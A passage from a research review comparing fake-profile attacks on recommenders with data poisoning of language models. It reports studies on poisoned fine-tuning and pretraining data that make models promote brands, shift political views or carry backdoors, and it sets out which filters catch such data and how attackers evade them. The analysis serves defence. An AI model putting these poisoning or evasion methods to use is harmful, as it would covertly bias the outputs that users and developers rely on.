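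These figures describe the core formula alone. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. This last rule adds little protection against accounts that already appear on both sides. The team therefore added a check, which X now uses, that recalculates a note's score from ratings the system requested from contributors and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker cannot choose which accounts receive a request, so if the system asked 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

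Attackers can also try to keep good notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes. The algorithm's filter removes raters who disagree too often with its decisions, and this worked while these bad raters were few. When they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the consensus the filter used to judge them, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. When they targeted only notes from one side, they had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and notes from the other side were unaffected. With polarised raters who preferred to rate certain kinds of notes, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress most of the targeted notes.

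The two studies differ on how many accounts an attack needs because they measure different things. Truong and colleagues' simulations spread the bad raters across all the notes, whereas Selvam and colleagues concentrated the added ratings on one note. About 1.15 million people had rated notes on X by June 2025, so 12% of them would be about 138,000 accounts. Concentrated attacks are therefore the more realistic threat, and the extra check targets them. Protection also keeps some helpful notes from being published. Even with only honest raters, the simulated algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in most conditions.

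*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes letting raters earn influence, much as in the influence limiter. It replaces the term $i_n$ with $\rho_u i_n$, where $\rho_u$ measures how closely a rater's judgements follow the quality of notes after accounting for viewpoint, so raters with a higher $\rho_u$ count for more. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy on widely rated notes. Simulated coordinated attacks also moved their targets' scores substantially less.

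This method estimates quality from all the ratings, including any fake ones, with no independent measure to check them against. The influence limiter, by contrast, tests a rater against Ana's own later opinion of a film. A group large enough to shift this method's estimate could therefore gain influence by agreeing with one another, which is how the bad raters in Truong and colleagues' simulations got past the existing filter.

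## How do poisoned examples make a language model promote something?

Fine-tuning makes the responses in the training set more probable, so an attacker can promote something by writing it into those responses. If every example of a certain kind of request names the same brand in the reply, the model learns to name that brand when it gets such a request. A fake profile influences a user-based recommender only if it resembles real users, which is why attackers add filler ratings to it. An attacker poisoning a language model needs no equivalent, because a training example affects the model whatever else its contributor submitted.

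Researchers first showed in 2023 that poisoned examples can make a language model promote something. Shu and colleagues altered instruction-tuning data so that the trained model inserted chosen content, such as a brand name, into its answers. Yan and colleagues introduced virtual prompt injection, in which the model behaves as if requests on a certain topic came with an extra instruction from the attacker, for example to describe a politician negatively. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used about 100 examples to change whether a model rated texts containing a chosen phrase as positive or negative. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned preference data by adding pairs in which the preferred answer was favourable to a chosen entity.

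Fendley and colleagues distinguish between poisoning attacks that make a model output a particular word and those that make its output meet a broader condition, such as containing an insult. A model can name a product without praising it, and it can also favour a political position that it never names.

### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

PoisonForge, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, measures the first aim in detail. They trained 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples of another task, which was to write a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts, or a story from a short summary. The researchers varied four features of the poisoned responses:

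- the type of entity, which was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name
- whether the entity was always the same (such as Guatemala) or any member of a category (such as Central American countries)
- whether each response mentioned it once or five times
- whether the response was about 100, 500 or 1,000 words long

An output counted as a success if it mentioned the entity at all. A poem can mention Guatemala without recommending it, so these rates may overstate how well the same examples would promote something.

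For 500-word poems, the average success rate was 38.8%. Each model's most vulnerable setting gave a rate between 57.1% and 91.5%. The average was lower for stories based on a summary (22.0%) and on a list of facts (12.3%), probably because these requests leave less freedom to add unrelated material.

The number of mentions made a large difference to the poems:

| Entity in the poisoned poems | One mention each | Five mentions each |
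|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Any member of a category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

Training went through the data six times, so the model processed 60 poisoned responses, containing either 60 or 300 mentions.

Attacks that promoted a whole category worked better with years than with names of people. When each poisoned poem mentioned years five times, 77.9% of the trained models' poems contained a year from the attacker's list. The poisoned examples used only seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average, so they had learned to insert a year rather than memorised particular ones. With names of people, the rate was 12.7%, and the models mostly repeated names from the examples. A defender who searches the data for one frequently repeated name could therefore miss an attack that promotes a category.

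Longer responses weakened the attack. With one mention of a fixed entity, the success rate fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000. In a follow-up with one model, changing only where the entity appeared in the 1,000-word responses changed the success rate by a factor of three or four, so the difficulty of writing longer texts is not the main reason for the drop.

The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On three models, LoRA gave an average success rate of 43.1%, compared with 4.7% when training adjusted all the parameters. Sun and colleagues think full training dilutes the poison. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, so larger training steps may explain part of the difference.

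On other tasks, the entity appeared in an average of only 0.47% of outputs, although two models averaged more than 1% and one setting reached 6.6%.

The design may have made the attack easier, because the clean examples included none of the target task. Although only 1% of the training set was poisoned, that 1% included every poem. Recommenders have a similar weakness, since a few fake profiles can outnumber the real ratings of an obscure film.

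### Why ordinary benchmarks miss it

Sun and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the originals on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Scores differed by 1.0 percentage point on average and by at most 3.4. In 16 of the 36 comparisons, the poisoned model did slightly better.

All three are multiple-choice tests that don't ask for poems, and the model only selects an option, so it has no chance to add an advertisement. A broad test of free writing could also miss the attack. If one request in a hundred is for a poem, and 40% of the poems name the entity, it will appear in only 0.4% of all outputs. Someone grading the poems one at a time may find nothing wrong, because a good poem can mention Guatemala.

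### Political slant that spreads to other topics

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) studied the second aim, changing the position a model takes, in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six political topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The answers conveyed a position without naming it. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers with the same leaning on one topic, after removing questions that also concerned the other topics. GPT-4 classified the trained models' answers as left, right or neutral, which gave a score of

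$$S = \text{share of right-leaning answers} - \text{share of left-leaning answers}$$

Both models generally moved in the intended direction, even on topics that were not in the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

Even 100 examples could shift a model's political leaning. Llama-2-7B already leaned left on the economy and race, and training it on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved its scores on both topics close to −1, the leftmost score possible. Its score on immigration, which had been roughly neutral, fell to about −0.7. Training on 100 right-leaning answers moved it well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration. Using 500 answers instead of 100 added little to the leftward shift but strengthened the rightward one.

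These small training sets contained only partisan answers. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers with 52,000 general examples, and this 2% share still shifted the model substantially. They did not test 100 partisan answers in a large neutral set, which would be closer to a real poisoning attack. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the trained models, but a standard political questionnaire and a different judge model gave similar results.

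When a slant spreads between topics, its source is harder to find, because a defender who notices a slant on science might search only the science examples. Brand preferences may spread less than political views. Political views on different topics often appear together in ordinary text, so a model has probably learned to connect them before fine-tuning, whereas liking a shoe brand implies little about someone's taste in phones. Kristina Lerman, one of the researchers, still lists companies promoting their own products among the possible abusers in *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024).

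*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested smaller amounts of slanted material in 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Between 25 and 100 of the 5,000 training examples answered questions about Joe Biden as a hostile television commentator might, so the aim was to demote him rather than promote him. The rest were book passages, so the data had no honest answers about Biden to offset the hostile ones. After five passes through the data, larger models had generally picked up more hostility than smaller ones, and the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.022). The Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service, came close to the maximum bias score.

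Other evidence on model size is mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, with 100 poisoned examples, a three-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the errors the attacker intended as a 770-million-parameter model. But Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and the attack's success, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model's size for protection.

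### Promotion through public comments

An attacker may also try to reach the pre-training data, which comes largely from web pages, some of which accept public comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined this route in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of web pages and ran them through the processing steps used for an open training set. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would reach the training data:

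$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The estimate multiplies the share of pages with comments by the share of inserted comments that survived text extraction and the share of the remaining pages that passed the filters. The result, 0.13%, exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the same training set, but the comparison assumes that the attacker targets the entire web crawl. The estimate may also be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that aren't visible in stored pages.

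The researchers then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For the largest model, this rate was 52.5% without poison, 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and 71.2% when 0.01% were.

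Most of the effect disappeared after clean instruction tuning. The largest model's rates were then 53.6% and 54.6%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Smaller models kept more of the preference. Comments can therefore influence a model's preferences, but the experiment gives little evidence that a finished assistant would recommend the product. It also measured probabilities rather than written recommendations, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

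### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

If the share matters, a developer can weaken an attack by adding clean data. If only the number matters, adding clean data won't help.

The strongest evidence for the number of poisoned examples needed comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger. Although 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, they worked about equally well in both. One hundred documents were not enough. In fine-tuning, increasing the unrelated clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

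*SilentCall* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 161 attempts to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a model that uses software tools. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples.

Those studies tested backdoors, but the experiment on public comments offers some evidence about promotion. Its larger models trained on proportionally more data, so poisoning the same share of the data meant more poisoned tokens. The table shows three results from before instruction tuning, with token counts calculated from the reported model sizes and poisoned shares.

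| Model parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |

The last two rows have similar numbers of poisoned tokens and similar effects, although their shares differ tenfold. This suggests that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share, but the models also differ in size, which could have affected the results.

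*Phantom Transfer* (2026), by contrast, found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, and concluded that the share of poisoned examples mattered. Its poisoned examples do not look promotional.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen an attack. They trained a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the answer gave an obsolete 19th-century name. When Michael then asked the model general questions, it rarely answered like someone from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use, it answered Michael that way 71.9% of the time. In the original examples, the bird question and the name Michael always appeared together, so either could explain the old-fashioned answer. The clean examples showed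 the bird question without an old-fashioned answer, so only the name Michael could still explain it.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simplified model, in which the strength of the learned behaviour is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Reducing both numbers to a tenth keeps the poisoned share the same but lowers the strength to 0.24. In this model, neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share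 determines the strength by itself.

The type of clean data may explain some of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated data but always included as many honest refusals of harmful requests as poisoned answers to them. Clean examples of the poisoned task can contradict the poison or help the model identify the trigger, while unrelated data does neither. Promotion without a trigger probably behaves differently from the bird example, because honest review summaries would directly contradict ones that advertise a brand, and nothing in the request would distinguish the two cases. The share of poisoned examples among the review summaries might then matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it does, because they included no honest examples of the target task.

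Whether an attacker needs a fixed number or a fixed share of poisoned examples affects how useful a robust method is when its guarantee depends on the poisoned share, as Yan and Van Roy's bound for recommenders does. Suppose a voting method like PORE trains many models, each on a random sample of 1,000 examples. With 250 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000, about 8% of the samples contain no poison, compared with about 78% in a set of a million. More data would therefore help this method if the attacker needed a fixed number of examples, even though it wouldn't help ordinary training. If the attacker needed a fixed share, they would have to add 2,500 examples to the larger set, and only about 8% of the samples would be clean again. A guarantee for the whole data set could still offer little protection for a rare task in which most of the examples are poisoned.

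### Evidence from outside research

The researchers staged these attacks themselves, and none of them reports a confirmed case of someone outside research poisoning fine-tuning data to promote something. The made-up Apollo-9 wristband reached real chatbots, but through web search rather than training. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because companies seldom publish their fine-tuning data and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the promotion.

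## What in a training corpus corresponds to a fake profile?

The closest match to a fake profile is the set of examples that one dishonest contributor supplied. A contributor can be a person, vendor, account or other source. A recommender's data already come as profiles, but a language-model developer would have to build the equivalent from text, which may not contain all the information needed.

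| In a recommender | In a training corpus | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | All examples from one contributor | A contributor identifier on every example |
| Item | Brand, person, country or position (the entity) | A list of entities and a way to recognise each mention |
| Rating | Stance that the response expresses towards the entity | A reliable way to measure stance |
| Filler ratings | The contributor's ordinary examples | Enough examples from each contributor |
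| Item's average rating | Average stance in a reference corpus, a collection believed to be clean | A reference corpus that mentions the entity |
| Rating time | Submission time | A date on every example |

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the method. Five contributors each wrote ten shopping answers about every brand they covered. A program scored each answer's stance from −2 (strongly against the brand) to +2 (strongly for it), and the table shows the averages. Jo is secretly promoting Duet and praises it as strongly as possible in all ten answers.

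| | Alto | Brio | Coda | Duet | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 3.7 |
| Goran | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | – | 2.7 |
| Hana | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.7 | 6.5 |
| Ivo | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 6.0 |
| Jo | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.0 | 28.9 |
| *Reference average* | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | |
| *Reference examples* | 400 | 200 | 100 | 20 | |

The score adapts RDMA, the earlier measure of a profile's distance from other people's ratings:

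$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{e}\frac{|s_{c,e}-\bar s_e|}{M_e}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of brands that contributor $c$ covered, and $s_{c,e}$ is the contributor's average stance on brand $e$. The reference corpus has $M_e$ examples about brand $e$, with an average stance of $\bar s_e$. Jo's score is more than four times the next highest, even though Jo's answers about the other three brands are closer to the reference overall than anyone else's.

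Now suppose the developer receives the same answers without the names. Forty of them are about Duet. Ten are Jo's, all with a +2, and the other 30 are from Farah, Hana and Ivo, who honestly gave Duet a +2 in five of them. All 15 answers with a +2 are equally far from the reference average, so the score cannot separate Jo's from the honest ones. With the names, the developer could see that Jo gave Duet the top stance ten times out of ten. If honest contributors give it 15% of the time, and independently, the chance that one would do so in ten out of ten answers is about 1 in 170 million.

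Discarding all 15 answers would remove the promotion, but the model would then learn a more negative view of Duet than the honest contributors hold. The remaining 25 answers have an average stance of −0.68, whereas all 30 honest answers average −0.23.

Several other profile measures stop working. A single answer usually mentions only one or two brands, so it has no filler ratings to compare with the averages. A correlation based on two shared brands is useless because it can only be 1 or −1. A developer can still monitor each brand, as some recommender detectors monitor each item. The average stance on Duet across the forty answers is about +0.3, well above the reference average. This suggests that something favours Duet but doesn't show which answers are responsible.

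### Do real data sets record who wrote what?

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training chatbots, comes closest to rating data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages from a project with more than 13,500 volunteers. The published record format includes a user identifier and a creation date for each message. Volunteers also rated each other's messages, but the published data give only the average and number of ratings. An outsider could therefore look for coordination among the writers but not among the raters. There are only about 11 human-written messages per volunteer, and a few heavy users wrote a large share of them, so most volunteers left little evidence to assess.

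TensorFlow's catalogue lists 15,014 examples in Dolly, a collection written by employees of the software company Databricks. Each example has a category, a context, an instruction and a response, but no author. Even if authors were recorded, each of the nearly 5,000 employees who contributed would have only about three examples on average. According to Tech Brew's *why databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), employees also edited each other's examples, so one example may have several authors.

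Authorship is even harder to define in large mixtures. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a fine-tuning mixture with 939,344 prompts from many collections. Its developers traced the parts of combined data sets by hand to check their licences, but this tracing identifies collections rather than people. Only 7,132 of the prompts come from OpenAssistant, while about 285,000 belong to sets that the developers generated by asking a language model to write from the perspective of invented characters. If one model wrote all of these, they would all have the same contributor identifier.

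Commercial vendors presumably know whom they paid for each example, but it is unclear how often they tell developers. A developer who knows only the vendor has to treat the five contributors in the worked example as one, and sees the vendor's +0.3 for Duet instead of Jo's +2.0. OWASP advises developers to track where data came from and to vet vendors rigorously. A developer could also require an anonymous contributor code on every example, which would let it compare contributors without knowing their names.

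An attacker can still weaken this evidence by using more accounts. Jo could submit the ten answers from ten accounts, each with a single +2 for Duet, and the trained model would be the same. These accounts would need no filler, so the attacker's main task is obtaining them. That may be hard if a vendor checks its contractors' identities and easy on an open volunteer site.

Submission times could help link such accounts, as they do in recommenders. But contractors often work in batches and to deadlines, so many similar examples may arrive together for innocent reasons.

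### How reliably can software turn text into ratings?

Software first has to find the entities through entity linking, which matches each mention in a text to an entry in a list of known entities. For example, it has to determine whether "duet" means the brand or a piece of music, and whether a product name refers to its maker. A missed mention has the same effect as a missing rating.

Stance detection then estimates whether the text supports or opposes the entity. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested it on 200 documents from a real pre-training collection. Two people first judged each document's stance on eight policy issues. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.48 on financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection. The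 language models tested as classifiers had an average precision of 77% and found 88% of the stances. These figures don't include errors in entity linking, because the researchers fixed the eight issues in advance.

Random mistakes partly cancel out over a contributor's ten answers, but not in a single answer. Systematic mistakes are worse. On news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier for political leaning recognised 75% of right-leaning texts but only 59% of left-leaning ones. A detector based on it would flag a right-wing campaign sooner than an equally large left-wing one.

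The software also has to separate different stances within one response. In Chaudhari and colleagues' broken-glass summary, the criticism accurately reflects the customer's opinion, and only the recommendation of Gibble is poison. A classifier that gives the whole response one score would mix the two.

### What if the promoted entity is unknown or new?

The worked example has four brands, but a real defender wouldn't know which entity to check. Checking every entity produces false alarms, as monitoring every item does in a recommender. At the earlier false-alarm rate of one in 740, a search over 10,000 entities would flag about 14 by chance.

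A new brand has no reference average. The defender could use the average in the suspect collection instead, but that fails if only Jo mentions Duet. Jo's stance would then be the average, and Jo's score would fall from 28.9 to 0.2, the lowest of the five. Fake profiles can control the average of an obscure film in the same way, but a recommender has an entry for the film before the attack begins.

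One remedy is to list names that appear repeatedly in the suspect collection but never in the reference corpus. This would find Gibble, but also every real product newer than the reference corpus. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for each task instead. For example, a summary of a product review should not recommend a different product. Such a rule needs no list of names, but it would be useless for shopping advice, where recommending a product is the correct response.

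### Why are political positions harder than brands?

Poisoned data can promote a position, which, unlike most brands, may not have a name. Chaudhari and colleagues trained one model to set children's poems in the United States, which it did in 76.0% of its outputs, and another to suggest meat dishes when summarising recipe reviews, which it did in 46.8%. The training examples could name different places and dishes, so a search for one repeated name might find nothing.

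Ceron and colleagues' eight policy issues are a reasonable attempt at a fixed list of items, but other researchers could divide politics differently. An attack can also affect issues it never mentions. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on material about race, its answers about science shifted too. People on different political sides also often write about different things. Ceron and colleagues found much overlap in topics, but left-leaning documents gave more attention to minority rights and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones to taxation and gun laws. Comparing contributors from opposite sides is therefore like comparing two users who have rated few of the same films.

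The hardest part is choosing a baseline. Ceron and colleagues classified 144,927 documents from one supervised fine-tuning collection and found 3,289 left-leaning and 523 right-leaning ones, a ratio of about 6.3 to 1. The classifier often mistook left-leaning texts for neutral, so the true ratio may be higher. If an attacker added 100 right-leaning documents, the ratio would fall to about 5.3 to 1. A defender whose baseline is equal numbers would conclude that the poison had made the collection fairer, while one whose baseline is the original collection would see a shift to the right. Public opinion would be a third baseline, but it differs between countries.

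Ceron and colleagues argue that real political neutrality is impossible and that developers should document what their data contain. They also point out that a description of a tax system becomes political when it puts slightly more emphasis on the system's inefficiencies, so even experts struggle to apply the label "neutral" consistently.

A baseline only has to be stable, not neutral, for a developer to detect a change, and there is some evidence that a stable one exists. Across four pre-training collections, average stances on the eight issues had a mean correlation of 0.96. However, the supervised fine-tuning collection had significantly stronger stances than the pre-training data on five of the eight issues, even though there was no known attack. A developer who used pre-training data as the reference for fine-tuning data would therefore get false alarms. An earlier version of the same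 fine-tuning collection would be a better reference, if the developer has reason to think it was clean.

Commercial tasks can have lopsided baselines too. Chaudhari and colleagues ran their review summaries through a tool that measures the polarity of language. It rated 61.4% of the clean summaries negative and 3.1% positive, compared with 32.9% negative and 19.0% positive for the poisoned ones. A defender who expected honest summaries to be balanced would have considered the poisoned set less biased.

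### Honest enthusiasts and minorities

A vendor may give cycling questions to a keen cyclist who recommends the same bicycle maker thirty times because they have ridden its bicycles for years. The cyclist's examples could produce the same score as Jo's. Jo has a hidden motive, but the examples don't record it.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters for removing spammers from among annotators, the people who label training data. It used two data sets with known spammers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the others. Removing fewer than 5% of the annotators worked best, and beyond that, every filter eventually moved the average answer further from the honest one. Spammers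 made up 15% of the annotators in the first data set and 19% in the second, so a filter that stayed within this limit would leave at least two-thirds of them in place.

Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat the same answer. They were mainly trying to save effort or failing quality checks. Someone who answers carefully on every topic except the promoted one would probably be even harder to find.

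Filtering contributors can also change what a model learns from the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from preference data, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a filter removes a minority along with the attackers, it may introduce a slant as large as the one the developer wanted to prevent.

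*NUTMEG* (2025) partly remedies this with a statistical model that allows different groups of annotators to have different correct answers. In simulations, the model estimated annotators' competence about equally well in the majority and the minority. But if a developer allows for groups that consistently disagree, a coordinated group of attackers could pass for one of them.

### Has anyone tried this on language-model data?

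A limited search found no published study that applies RDMA or another fake-profile detector to instruction or preference data. Simpler forms of contributor screening do exist. OpenAssistant, for example, gave its moderators a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. Moderators could delete a user's messages one at a time or all at once. This works against people whose contributions annoy others, but a helpful answer that recommends a brand may get good ratings.

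Preference data seem a more natural place to try such detectors, because annotators choose between answers and leave less text to interpret. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that annotators legitimately differ, and no correct label exists to check them against. Developers have also had reasons to tolerate disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers banned a few annotators for very poor work but did not filter the rest by agreement, because they expected diverse data to be valuable.

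The nearest published method protects a leaderboard rather than training data. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tests each voter's record $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with

$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i \mid \text{honest})$$

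$T$ is high when the votes are improbable for an honest voter. The test flags a voter if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters have a $T$ at least as high.

The detection method identified attackers who always voted for their target and otherwise voted at random. Attackers who followed the public ranking in their other votes easily avoided detection, much as an average attack copies the public's ratings of filler items. The researchers therefore proposed publishing a ranking with small random errors. Attackers who copy the errors can then be identified, but larger errors make the ranking less accurate for everyone else. The method benefits from conditions that fine-tuning text often lacks, including a record of each user's votes and a fixed list of models.

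*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method that examines items first and then accounts. It compares the distribution of an item's ratings with a reference distribution and subtracts the difference expected from chance alone. It then adds up this evidence for each account across the items that account rated. In the worked example, the first step would find 15 top stances among the forty answers about Duet, compared with the six expected at the 15% rate. The second step would add evidence against Jo, but also against Farah, Hana and Ivo, who wrote about Duet too. Jo would stand out only after promoting several brands that the others had not all covered, and only if the developer had kept the contributors' names.

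## Which filters find openly promotional examples in a training corpus?

A developer who doesn't know who wrote each example can still screen its text or its effect on the model. An example is openly promotional if its text names the promoted entity or argues for the promoted position, as the Gibble summaries did. Most filters for such examples closely resemble a recommender detector, but researchers have tested only some of these filters on promotion. Much of the evidence comes from trigger backdoors, where the poisoned examples share a trigger and often a fixed response.

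| Filter | What it flags | Closest recommender method | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Words much more common than in a reference corpus | Monitoring each item's ratings | Promotion |
| Embedding neighbours | Clusters that the reference corpus lacks | Similarity to top neighbours (DegSim) | Promotion |
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds improbable | Likelihood-ratio test | Promotion, backdoors |
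| Language model judge | Examples that another model finds suspicious | Target-item analysis | Promotion |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Unusual activity inside the network | VarSelect, clustering of users | Backdoors |
| Gradient filters | Examples that would change the model in an unusual way | Single-profile measures, clustering | Backdoors |
| Influence filters | Examples with a large effect on chosen outputs | Influence limiter | Slanted summaries, harmful behaviour |

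### Turkeys and the United Kingdom

In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) carried out poisoning attacks and tested filters against them. They tried to make a 12-billion-parameter model favour either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom during an otherwise normal training run that taught it to give shorter answers. In their reinforcement-learning attack, the model answered 500 prompts, and graders gave one reward for short answers and another for praising the entity. The reward for praise only matters if the model talks about the entity, so they replaced some ordinary prompts with ones that invited it to, such as a request for the best British shortbread brand. The filters examined the prompts, so they were looking for the subject of the promotion rather than the praise, which came from the reward.

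The ordinary prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, which mentions the UK in 2.2% of its examples and turkeys in 0.1%. This difference matters to the word-frequency filter, which calculates for each word $w$

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f_S(w)}{f_R(w) + 1/|R|}$$

Here $f_S(w)$ is the share of all words in the suspect collection that are $w$, and $f_R(w)$ is the same share in the reference corpus. $|R|$ is the number of examples in the reference corpus, and the term $1/|R|$ avoids division by zero. The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the filter on another clean collection and chose the lowest value at which it removed no more than 5% of the examples.

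For a simplified illustration, we can count examples instead of words and ignore the added term. If a quarter of the suspect prompts are poisoned and all of those mention the entity, mentions of turkeys are about 250 times as common as in Alpaca, and mentions of the UK about 12 times. If only one prompt in a thousand is poisoned, the ratios are 2.0 and 1.05. An attacker is therefore much harder to detect when promoting something that people often discuss.

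The added term can also make a new name hard to detect. Suppose "Gibble" occurs once in each of 25 examples in a collection of 10,000 that average 50 words, and never in a reference corpus of 10,000 examples. Its ratio is then (25/500,000) × 10,000, or 0.5, which is lower than an ordinary word's. The list of new names suggested earlier would avoid this problem.

The embedding filter compares meanings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each example $i$, the filter calculates

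$$\Delta_i = s_S(i) - s_R(i)$$

where $s_S(i)$ is the similarity between $i$ and its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the suspect collection, and $s_R(i)$ is the same for the reference corpus. In each case $k$ is 3% of the collection's size. A high $\Delta_i$ means that the example sits in a cluster with no equivalent in the reference corpus. DegSim, the recommender measure, has no such reference to subtract, so it cannot separate a suspicious cluster from a normal one in this way.

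GPT-5-mini, a language model, also served as a judge. The table gives each filter's true-positive rate followed by its false-positive rate. In the last column, the attacker's prompts were real Alpaca prompts that happened to invite talk of the UK.

| Filter | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | UK, 25% poisoned | UK, Alpaca prompts, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
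| Embedding neighbours | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| Language model judge | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Removing 10% at random | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |

The turkey prompts formed a compact cluster, which made them easier for the embedding filter to find. The prompts about the UK ranged from church services to university enrolment, and no filter found more than 11% of the handmade ones. The judge found 23% of the UK prompts taken from Alpaca, but it also removed 16% of the clean prompts. When the attacker had removed every open mention of the entity from the fine-tuning examples, the filters found between 2% and 16% of them.

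The embedding filter would cut the poisoned share of the turkey prompts from 25% to about 10%. For the handmade UK prompts, the share would stay at 23% or more with any of the filters. The trained models' preference for the entity fell in nearly every reinforcement-learning run after filtering, but it fell about as much after random removal, which leaves the poisoned share almost unchanged. Draganov and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the UK attacks had weakened by chance. The filters consistently did better than random removal only for turkeys.

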